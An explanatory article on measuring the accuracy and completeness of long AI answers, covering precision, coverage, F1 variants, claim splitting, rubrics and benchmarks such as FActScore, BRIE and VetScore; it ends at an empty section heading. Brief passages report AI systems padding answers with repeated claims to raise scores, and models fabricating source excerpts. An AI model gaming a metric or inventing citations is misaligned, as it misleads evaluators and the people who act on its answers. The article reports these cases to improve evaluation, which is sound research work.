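# Accuracy and completeness in long AI answers: how frontier models differ and how to choose between them

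## Accuracy and completeness as two separate measurements

A long answer from an AI model can be inaccurate, because it states something false, or incomplete, because it leaves out something the reader needed to know. Researchers who grade long answers measure accuracy and completeness separately, because an answer can do very well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, assigns every grading criterion to one of five categories, which include accuracy and completeness. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the two are separate because an answer with no errors may still omit a key step or a risk.

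### One question, two answers

Suppose the manager of a small company asks a chatbot what the company must tell people when it collects their personal data through a new sign-up form on its website. Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), retained in British law as *Information to be provided where personal data are collected*, lists the required items. They include who the company is and how to reach it, how to reach its data protection officer if it has one, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, and who will receive them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to be informed (transparency)*, refers to the required information as points 1 to 12. Those twelve points can serve as the reference set, the list of points that a complete answer should contain.

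Answer A, the first of two invented examples, makes nine claims. A claim is one short statement that a checker can test on its own, such as "the company must say why it wants the data". All nine are correct, and each matches a different point on the list. The answer leaves out three points, which are called omissions: how long the company will keep the data, the right to complain to a regulator, and whether a computer will make decisions about the person automatically.

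Answer B makes sixteen claims. Twelve are correct and cover all twelve points. The other four are false: that the company has 30 days after collecting the data to inform people, that every company must appoint a data protection officer, that the regulator must approve the wording of the notice first, and that each person must sign it. The 30-day claim is a contradiction, meaning that it conflicts with the evidence, because Article 13 requires the company to inform people when it obtains the data. The signature claim is also false, but a checker with only Article 13 would find no mention of signatures there.

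Precision is the share of an answer's claims that pass the check, which here means comparing them with the law. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the reference set that the answer contains.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 9 | 16 |
| Correct claims | 9 | 12 |
| Points covered, out of 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Precision | 9/9 = 1.00 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Coverage | 9/12 = 0.75 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
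| F1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Precision divides by the number of claims the answer makes, while coverage divides by the number of points on a list that doesn't depend on the answer. If A added a true tenth claim about the size of the fines, its precision would stay at 1.00, and its coverage would stay at 0.75 because fines are not among the twelve points.

The last row of the table is the usual way to boil the pair down to one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and coverage (R, for recall):

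F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For answer A that is 2 × 1.00 × 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.857. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An answer with precision 1.00 and coverage 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give it 0.55. But the formula treats P and R alike, so swapping them changes nothing, and A and B tie. (Other formulas weight one of the two more heavily.)

Both answers have an F1 of 0.857, but they cause different problems for the manager, and the score doesn't show which problem to expect. If the company uses A, it publishes a notice with three gaps, and nothing on the page shows they are there. If it uses B, it publishes a full notice, but it first waits for an approval that nobody requires and may inform people a month late.

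Near-ties like this also occur in real data. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) scored six models on 200 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. Qwen2.5-7B had 36.5% precision and 34.7% coverage, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had lower precision (28.6%) but higher coverage (44.4%). Their F1 scores, averaged answer by answer, were 30.7 and 30.4. The low absolute numbers are a poor guide to current systems, because both models are small and long overtaken by newer ones, and a claim failed whenever the retrieved documents did not support it. The near-tie still illustrates how F1 can hide substantial differences in precision and coverage.

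### Short factual questions

Much of the published evidence on AI accuracy comes from questions that ask for a single fact, so any correct answer is also complete. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 such questions, for example which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst). For a similar test, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires that each question target exactly one fact and that the expected answer be short, like a name or a number.

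A model can also decline to answer, so graders mark responses to short questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Models differ widely in how often they decline. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a few lines instructing models to guess, and the average rate of declining among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%.

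*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of short questions that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, allows models to decline to answer and reports two separate figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Neither figure measures omissions from a long answer.

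The label "F1" causes some confusion here because Haas and colleagues use it for a different pair of numbers. Their F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, those shares are 0.60 and 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. F1 scores from short-question and long-answer tests therefore use the same formula but combine different measurements.

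### Splitting an answer and checking its claims

Most researchers measure the precision of long answers with the same four-step procedure, which *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) standardized. In that study, three AI systems wrote short biographies of 183 people, and human checkers compared the biographies with Wikipedia.

The first step is to split the answer into claims, because a single sentence can mix true and false ones. Answer B, for example, includes the sentence "Within 30 days of collecting the data, the company must tell people who it is and why it wants the data." That sentence holds three claims, one false and two true, so a single mark for it would be misleading. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not. A language model usually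 does the splitting now. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a version in which software cuts the text into sentences and a model extracts the claims from each. The claims also have to be checkable. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) asks for statements that evidence can show to be true or false, which rules out "a friendly notice builds trust".

Next, the program searches for evidence on each claim in a source the researchers chose in advance, often Wikipedia or the web, and keeps the most relevant passages. *Stick to What You Know* keeps five per claim when it checks biographies. The number of searches grows quickly because a long answer contains dozens of claims, many about the same subject. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared five existing checkers in *EAVer* and found that they ran between 16 and 107 searches per answer. Their own checker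 groups related claims, reuses what it has already found, and needs about three searches.

In the third step, a checker compares each claim with its evidence and labels the claim. In the original FActScore study, people did this at a cost of about $4 per biography. Today the checker is normally a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. Other schemes separate claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't address, so B's 30-day deadline and its signature requirement would get different labels.

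The last step is to calculate the answer's precision, s/n, where n is the number of claims in the answer and s is the number that the source supports. Every claim has the same weight, whether it gives the legal basis for using someone's data or the company's postal address. A model's FActScore is the average of s/n over the prompts it answered, excluding any it declined.

Min and colleagues got a FActScore of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. The best automatic versions of the procedure came within two percentage points of the human scores. But mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, and the labels on individual claims are much less reliable. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker labels an unsupported claim as supported, a mistake that raises the measured precision. Claude Opus 4.8, working without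 search, made this mistake on 69% of the unsupported claims in one test set and 42% in another. The checker they trained themselves, which does search, still made it on 42% and 36%.

### The answer with one safe fact

A one-sentence biography of Mary I of England, "Mary I was Queen of England", gets a perfect FActScore of 1.00 because it makes one claim and Wikipedia supports it. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) describes this as rewarding abstention, since a model can raise its score by writing less.

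Min and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their score "considers precision but not recall". Their example is a four-sentence biography of Mary I that has high precision but recounts her exclusion from the line of succession without explaining how she got back into it and became queen. Their results show that precision alone can also hide differences between models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims to ChatGPT's 37, and GPT-4 declined fewer prompts.

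Min and colleagues recommended reporting the number of claims and how often the model declined to answer alongside the score. This helps, but the number of claims is a poor measure of coverage. An answer could make sixty true statements about Mary's wardrobe and still omit how she came to the throne. F1@K, a later measure described in *FactCorrector* (2026), has the same weakness because it gives full marks for coverage to any answer with at least K supported claims. To detect omissions, a grader needs a list of what the answer should include.

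To measure completeness, evaluators take each point on a reference list and look for it in the answer. Jafari and colleagues build the list automatically by retrieving documents on the question and extracting facts from them. They then give a judge model the answer's claims and one fact at a time. The judge must assume the fact is true, and may count it as covered only if a careful reader who had seen nothing but those claims would be confident of it. Coverage is the share of listed facts that are covered.

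Far fewer researchers have measured recall than precision. As late as July 2026, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* described the work on recall as "a thinner thread". This is probably because researchers can check a claim about almost anyone against Wikipedia, but they have to write a new list of what a good answer should contain for every question.

### Rubrics

In professional fields, experts often write that list by hand as a rubric, a set of criteria that a person or a judge model uses to grade an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the task. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric gives a score for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric gives a series of yes-or-no decisions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical answers,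 uses atomic rubrics with 30 criteria for each clinical case. The judge model, GPT-5.1, receives the case, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason.

The twelve GDPR points would convert directly into a rubric like that, with criteria such as "states how long the company will keep the data", and coverage would be the share of criteria met. But many rubrics, including HealthBench's, also contain criteria about accuracy, so the total mixes the two measurements. A rubric also tests only for what its writers thought of. Answer B would get full marks despite its invented signature requirement, unless someone had written a criterion against that particular error. Artificial Analysis addresses this problem in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey by also checking every piece of work against the source documents. Work that meets every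 criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, which is a false statement serious enough to matter.

Neither people nor models apply the criteria consistently. In *SoK*, a review of how to grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) cites a German practice exam on which 15 or 16 markers graded each script using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Rubrics narrow such gaps but do not close them. Nagl also reports that judge models' marks drift from one run to the next and that these models favour long answers. A judge that favours length could put B above A just because B is longer.

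## Precision: three meanings of a wrong claim

Researchers use "precision" for three different checks on an answer's claims: whether each claim is true, whether a particular set of documents supports it, or whether it also appears in a reference answer, a good answer prepared in advance for comparison. So a reader who sees "precision 0.43" can't tell whether the model invented more than half of its answer or just wrote more than the reference answer contains.

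### One claim, three checks

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography includes the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not support the claim, so a checker that sees only that page will fail it, even though the film's own page supports it. A grader that compared the biography with a short reference biography of Flaherty would probably fail the claim too, because few biographers would include another man's directing credit.

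A false claim can also pass a precision check. If a hospital note wrongly lists a penicillin allergy and a model repeats it, the record supports the false claim, and a reference answer drawn from the same record would contain it.

| Checked against | A claim fails if | A failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The world | it is false | an error |
| Supplied or retrieved documents | they do not support it | an error, or a gap in the documents |
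| A reference answer | the reference answer does not contain it | an error, or true extra content |

The results depend a lot on how claims are checked. Zhao and colleagues asked three people with full internet access to judge 786 claims from biographies, and took the majority view as the truth. The FActScore procedure, which checks claims against one Wikipedia page, matched the majority view on 70% of the claims. When the researchers used a web search to recheck the claims that failed on Wikipedia, agreement rose to 89%.

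*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia et al., 2025) scored 300 medical answers in several ways. A Llama model had produced the answers by rewriting doctors' Reddit replies, adding explanations and sympathy but keeping the doctors' advice. Of the claims in the answers, 93% passed a check against the doctor's original reply, 70% passed when GPT-4o judged them from its own knowledge, and 63% passed a check against a library of medical texts. The 93% is good evidence that the rewriting stayed close to the originals, but it isn't evidence that the doctors were right. The 63% probably underestimates how many claims were true, since the researchers found that true claims failed mainly because the search turned up no relevant passage.

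Checking a claim against documents also works only if the documents are real, because a claim that matches a fabricated excerpt would pass. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer veterinary questions and quote a source excerpt for each claim. Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fabricated under 1%.

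### BRIE: low precision with little invention

The clearest case of a misleading precision figure comes from BRIE, a Stanford test published in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, September 2026). Its questions are ones a doctor might ask about a patient's history when admitting them to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers from the notes of 68 patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Fifteen physicians then reviewed the questions and answers, with two physicians per question, and 508 of the 675 questions remained.

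The researchers tested nine models and supplied the records in five ways:

- the most recent notes, as many as the model could take in
- the most recent notes up to 180,000 tokens (words or pieces of words)
- the 50 passages that best matched the question's keywords
- the 50 passages closest to the question in meaning
- search tools, with which the model looked through the notes itself (only for the two Claude models)

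A judge model compared each answer with the reference answer in both directions, once for coverage and once for precision. With as many recent notes as each model could take in, the results were:

| Model | Coverage | Precision against the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.64 |
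| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.48 |

(The paper's main text gives Opus 4.7's coverage as 0.78.) Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since, so the table is more useful for understanding the measurement than for choosing a model.

Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest coverage and the lowest precision. Its precision is low because it includes content that the reference answers leave out. Those answers are short, with a median of five supporting facts, and anything a model adds counts against it. The score therefore doesn't mean that 57% of Opus 4.7's claims were wrong, or that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much safer. For 50 of the questions, Cahoon and colleagues searched the patient's notes for the claims missing from the reference answer and found support for 99.2% of them. That rate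 is an average over all the models, but if it holds for Opus 4.7, the model's precision measured against the notes was above 0.99.

This check was lenient in that a single supporting passage in any note was enough. A claim that a patient takes a drug could pass because of an old note, even if a later note says the patient stopped. The paper also describes an answer in which Opus 4.7, asked about a patient's latest urinary tract infection, mixed up separate hospital admissions. Such an answer can mislead a doctor even if a note supports each claim. The 99.2% therefore rules out widespread fabrication, but not mistakes about timing or about which facts belong together.

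Cahoon and colleagues conclude that the main failure is omission, not hallucination. Even the best combination of model and method missed about a fifth of the facts in the reference answers. In summarizing one patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly listed episodes in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that doctors measure to diagnose pancreatitis, was normal. That omission could lead to a wrong diagnosis. They add that omissions may be more dangerous than hallucinations, because a doctor can't spot them without going through the chart. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure harm, and they counted every fact equally.

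Some of the apparent omissions are also differences of opinion. The two reviewing physicians both accepted the reference answer for only 308 of the 508 questions. They disagreed about completeness on 116 entries and about consistency with the record on 41, so even experts find it harder to agree on what an answer should include than on whether it is right. Cahoon and colleagues then wrote alternative reference answers for 100 questions, and four more physicians checked them. Of these questions, 87 had at least one other valid reading, and usually about three. For example, a question about a patient's past infections might mean all of them or only the latest.

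Scoring each answer against the reference that suited it best raised coverage by 0.12 and precision by 0.14 on average. Using a single reference therefore understates how well models do, but probably by less than these figures, since taking the best of several scores can only raise a result. The rankings also changed, with Kimi K2.6, using notes up to 180,000 tokens, rising from tenth to fourth on coverage, though every system still left things out.

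### "Not supported" and "contradicted"

A checker with only two labels, supported and not supported, gives the same label to claims that the documents contradict and claims that they neither support nor contradict.

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, show how much depends on the pile. They had a Llama model answer 200 questions from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum, and split each answer into about 22 claims. Then they ran the same checker on the same claims twice, with different evidence. The counts are averages per answer:

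| Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5 | 0 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Google Search | 16 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |

Precision nearly tripled even though the answers had not changed. Almost all of the change came from claims moving from undecided to supported. With Wikipedia as evidence, the checker marked three quarters of the claims as unsupported, but on average it found almost none that the evidence contradicted.

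The three counts also give a range for the share of false claims, if the labels and the sources are right. The low end counts only the contradicted claims as false, and the high end adds all the undecided ones. The precision figure gives only the high end. With Wikipedia the range is 0% to 76%, which is too wide to be much use to a reader. With Google Search it is about 5% to 27%.

The low end matters because counting only contradictions misses some errors. Often no source contradicts an invented detail, such as the signature requirement in the GDPR example. The two labels also call for different responses from readers, who should correct or drop a claim that contradicts the evidence but search further when a claim lacks support.

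Jafari and colleagues report the labels separately. "Not supported" was the largest category for all six models and all three question sets. Contradictions were less common and appeared most often in biographies, probably because biographies are full of dates and places that a source can contradict. Precision on these biographies was between 6% and 14%. GPT-4o mini scored 13%, although the older ChatGPT had scored 58% on the same 183 people in the original FActScore study. Zhao and colleagues, who checked claims against Wikipedia and then the web, put GPT-4o above 90% on those people. The models very probably do not differ this much. Jafari and colleagues checked claims against a small set of retrieved passages, which will not contain most of the facts a model has learned about a person.

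The strictness of the checker also matters. Given the same Wikipedia passages, the judge model passed 15 claims per answer with the older FActScore instructions, while the stricter checker passed 5. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that some of the extra passes are mistakes, as many extra passes were on a set of biographies with human labels. A precision figure should therefore at least be accompanied by the evidence used and the number of failures that were contradictions.

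### How splitting an answer distorts its precision

All of these figures depend on a list of claims that a language model extracted from the answer, and errors in that list can make a score too high or too low.

Easy or repeated claims raise precision. An answer with ten claims, six of them correct, has a precision of 0.60. If it repeats one of its correct claims ten more times, it has 16 correct claims out of 20, and its precision rises to 0.80. *Core* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which a "biography" of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is a human can get a perfect score. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and different from one another.

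For ordinary answers the problem seems modest. In *DnDScore* (2024), applying this filter changed FActScore results by at most two percentage points for all but one of the splitting methods tested, and by almost four for the other. Repetition matters more if developers train or select models on the score, because a model can then raise its score by padding its answers. However, Huang and colleagues found that the filter threw out good and bad claims at about the same rate on their medical answers.

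Badly extracted claims usually lower the score, but models are good at splitting plain factual text into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims extracted from answers about people, science and geography. All but one were faithful to the answer, and only 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

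Medical advice is harder to split into claims because it is full of conditions, instructions and reassurance. Huang and colleagues give the example of a sentence telling a patient that if their tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows those tests better. The FActScore method turned this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and they may recommend that you see a specialist. The first two were not in the original sentence. The third omits the condition, and no checker could tell who "they" are. In the same way, "stop the drug if you get a rash" could become "stop the drug", which is different and possibly dangerous advice.

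Huang and colleagues checked the claims from three answers by hand. Only 14 of the 75 claims that the FActScore method produced were valid. Their own method, with instructions and examples written for medicine, produced 39 claims, of which 28 were valid. Another method, VeriScore, was right on 9 of its 10 claims, but it gets there by skipping most of the answer, and for 44 of the 300 answers it found no claims at all. Three answers are a tiny sample, but the scores for all 300 show the same pattern. Each column gives the precision of the same answers:

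| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Judged by GPT-4o's own knowledge | Against medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 65% |

Changing the splitting method moved precision by up to 50 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst models in many comparisons. A method can also look good by extracting only the claims that are easy to verify. A few bad claims pass because a statement that has lost its details can be so vague that almost any medical text seems to support it. The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

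### One dangerous error among many safe statements

Even with a perfect list of claims, ordinary precision gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong publication year. In an answer with 25 claims, either mistake lowers precision by four percentage points.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a crucial error lowers precision. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then falsify the most important piece of information in every answer while changing as little else as possible. When the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answer begins by calling him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache, and the rest of the paragraph is unchanged. For questions like this, which have one right answer, average precision fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%.

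Their alternative is to have a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is correct. Precision on the vital claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. The share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim rose from 45% to 90%.

These measures are clearly more sensitive, but they still don't detect crucial errors reliably. The 45% is the rate for answers that nobody had tampered with. On open-ended requests, such as "tell me about George Washington", the gain was small. Falsifying the key fact lowered precision on vital claims by 7 points and ordinary precision by 5. The model labelled 11 of the 29 claims in such answers as vital, so the crucial error was again only one of many claims being counted. Weighting also doesn't help precision detect omissions, so when the researchers deleted the key fact instead of falsifying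 it, both kinds of precision changed by a point at most.

Wanner and colleagues leave open what the weights should be. Kartáč and colleagues propose weighting by harm. In VetScore, a judge model rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), according to what could happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. If w is a claim's harm rating, and v is 1 when the cited excerpts support the claim and 0 when they don't, the score is

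score = Σ wᵖv / Σ wᵖ, with p = 2.426

The exponent increases the weights from 1 for the lowest rating to about 5, 14, 29 and 50 for the higher ones. The researchers chose it so that the most dangerous claims would carry half the total weight if an answer had the same number of claims at each level.

Suppose an answer has nine supported claims, each with a harm rating of 2, and one unsupported drug dose with a rating of 5. Its ordinary precision is 0.90, but its VetScore is 0.49. If the excerpts instead support the dose and eight claims rated 2, and the only unsupported claim is the year of a study, rated 1, ordinary precision is still 0.90 but the VetScore is 0.99.

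Kartáč and colleagues report that their scores correlate highly with the judgements of veterinary experts. But VetScore still checks claims against documents, so it fails a correct dose that has no citation and passes a wrong dose if the excerpt contains the same mistake.

Weighting by importance to the question and weighting by harm can also give different results. Suppose an owner asks how long a cat should stay on an antibiotic, and the answer also includes a dose for a painkiller. Wanner and colleagues' method would probably label the painkiller dose less important because it doesn't answer the question. But the dose could kill the cat, so VetScore would give it close to the maximum weight. Harm seems the better basis for professional advice, since people act on things they didn't ask about.

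## Coverage: deciding what a complete answer should contain

Graders can rate the harm only of claims that an answer makes. If an answer about a cat's antibiotic omits the dose, the grader has no dose to rate, but the owner may guess one and get it wrong. Dejl, Barry and colleagues argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that omissions in sensitive fields can do as much harm as false statements.

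To count omissions, an evaluator must first decide what the answer should have contained, and no way of deciding is neutral. Researchers have measured completeness against a target number of facts, a list of subtopics, facts from retrieved documents, experts' checklists and, in a few fields, data that contain every relevant fact.

### A target number of facts

The cheapest method does without a list. In 2024 Wei and colleagues released the LongFact questions together with SAFE, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks them with web searches. They scored models with F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage. If the evidence supports S of an answer's T claims, its precision is S/T as usual, and its coverage, as Song, Kim and Iyyer set out in *VERISCORE* (2024), is

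R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says it is infeasible to define every fact that an open-ended answer should contain, and treats K as the number of facts the user wants. In practice, researchers don't usually ask users how many facts they want. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they were testing.

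The choice of K can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose answer C contains 64 correct claims and 16 wrong ones, while answer D contains 51 correct claims and no wrong ones.

| | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Coverage at K = 64 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1@64 | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Coverage at K = 178 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| F1@178 | 0.496 | 0.445 |

At K = 64 the answers score almost the same, and at K = 178 the one with sixteen errors scores clearly higher. Evaluations have used both values of K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, the best model on LongFact at the time, scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178.

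The change follows from the formula for F1@K, which simplifies to 2S/(T + K) when S is below K. An extra claim adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is correct. On average, it raises the score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. For answer D, that threshold is 44% at K = 64 but only 22% at K = 178. At K = 178, adding guesses that were wrong three times out of four would raise D's score on average.

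Using the median also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing this set moved K enough to shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Adding a wordier model could therefore lower another model's ranking.

Then there is the question of what the K claims are about. True claims that do not address the question count in full. When Amatya and colleagues had a judge model remove them, the measured coverage of Llama 3.1 8B on general factual requests fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The real drop is probably smaller, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals they looked at. The way a program splits the text matters too. Song and colleagues show that SAFE, before it filters claims for relevance, can turn a description of Longwood House into four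 claims:

- it is a place
- it is a Napoleonic museum
- it is one of the best Napoleonic museums
- it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world

That is one fact, or perhaps two, but it would go a sixteenth of the way towards a target of 64.

### A list of subtopics

An evaluator can't tell from a count of its claims that an answer about coffee and health discussed only the benefits. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Samarinas, Krubner et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce ICAT, which measures coverage against a list of subtopics. ICAT splits an answer into claims, discards those it can't verify, and matches the rest to the subtopics. Coverage is the share of subtopics with at least one verified claim.

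This measure of topical coverage records only whether an answer mentions each topic, not how much it says about it. For example, one true sentence about anxiety is enough to cover coffee's effects on mental health. An answer that also explained who should cut down, and by how much, would score no higher.

The low bar does make the measure fairly stable. Samarinas and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three open models from the same period on 50 search queries. Organizers of a search-engine competition had already written up to seven subtopics for each query. When Samarinas and colleagues verified claims with web search instead of an old archive of web pages, the share of GPT-4's claims that passed rose from 34% to 75%, but its coverage rose only from 45% to 55%, presumably because many subtopics already had the one verified claim they needed.

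Changing who wrote the list affected the comparison more. With human-written subtopics and web search, GPT-4 scored 0.55 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.56. With subtopics written by a small Llama model, GPT-4 scored 0.54 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.49. Samarinas and colleagues warn that a model may gain an unfair advantage when a related model writes the list, though here Llama 3 70B did worse.

The automatic scores also agree only modestly with human judgments. Crowd workers marked which human-written subtopics they found in each answer. The best version of ICAT had a correlation of 0.53 with the workers' coverage scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a model wrote the subtopics and the program used web search, the correlation was at most 0.06. Samarinas and colleagues say the generated lists were often fuller than the human ones, which would lower the correlation without making the lists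 worse. They may be right, but they did not test this systematically.

### Facts from retrieved documents

Jafari and colleagues use a finer list, made up of the individual facts that their program extracts from retrieved documents. The program merges duplicates, and a judge model rates each remaining fact from 1 to 5 twice: for relevance (r), meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience (s), meaning how central it is to the subject. The two ratings give the fact a weight:

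weight = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

The settings α and β control how much each rating counts, and both are 1 in the main version. Weighted coverage is the total weight of the listed facts that appear in the answer, divided by the total weight of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the request is for a short biography of Mary I, and the list has four facts with invented ratings:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
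|---|---|---|---|
| She was queen of England from 1553 to 1558 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She restored Catholicism | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| She married Philip of Spain | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| She played the virginals, a keyboard instrument | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

A biography that leaves out only the virginals and one that leaves out only her reign both have an ordinary coverage of 0.75, but the first has a weighted coverage of 0.95 and the second has 0.64.

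With every listed fact counted equally, the six models Jafari and colleagues tested covered 3% to 11% of the facts in biographies, 30% to 44% on LongFact, and 4% to 9% on a third set of requests, which a model had derived from web pages. For the biographies and the third set, the results support the abstract's claim that models do much better on precision than on coverage. On LongFact, however, three of the six models (Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) had higher coverage than precision. All six models are small or old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Jafari and colleagues also found that models were better at including the few most important facts than at covering the whole list.

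The very low figures for biographies partly reflect how the facts on the list were chosen. The extracting model had instructions to choose facts that offer "new insights or something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. A biography that leaves out the unusual facts on someone's Wikipedia page may still be good. Retrieval can also make scores too high, because if the search misses a document, an answer loses nothing for omitting what was in it.

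### Experts' checklists

People who write professional documents for a living can say what those documents must contain. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) includes 11 such writing tasks from nine fields, each with a checklist that experts wrote or approved. A summary of a court case for lawyers, for example, has to give the cause of action, the law it rests on and the remedy the plaintiff wants. According to an earlier version of the paper (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), the 26-item checklist for this task took more than ten hours of expert work.

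To score an answer, one model copies out whatever the answer says about each checklist item. The researchers did the same beforehand for a reference document written by a person. A judge model then compares the two item by item. An item counts towards coverage if the answer contains what the reference says about it, and towards precision if the reference contains what the answer says.

The best of the 15 models in the 2026 version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of only 33.4 out of 100. Ruan and colleagues report that models addressed the required points, but that what they wrote was "far from correct". In the earlier version, which tested 11 older models, the models produced content for more than 67% of the checklist items, but the best average F1 was 26.8. For example, a case summary might include the remedy, as the checklist requires, but say that the plaintiff wants damages when she is asking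 for an injunction. A grader who only looked for the topic would mark the item as covered, and a lawyer might also miss the error because the summary looks complete.

In one task, which was to summarize companies' environmental, social and governance reports, models that addressed more of the checklist tended to write lower-quality summaries, as measured by F1 score. Ruan and colleagues suggest that models can tell from the reports' structure which topics a summary should mention, but not which of the many details matter to investors and others.

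An item can fail because the answer omits one detail in the single reference document or adds a true detail that the document lacks, so the low scores don't mean that two thirds of what the models wrote was false. BRIE's short reference answers caused the same problem with hospital records. Still, a checklist like this comes closer than a subtopic list to what a professional reader would check.

Experts can also leave things out of a checklist, and *Rubricon* (2026) describes an automatic test for such gaps. A model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion. A second prompt then asks which facts, caveats, safety issues or follow-up steps a careful expert would have included but the answer lacks. The twelve GDPR points would probably fail this test, because they set out what a company must tell people but not when. It is hard to know when to stop, because a model asked what is missing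 can nearly always name something.

### Deciding whether an answer covers a point

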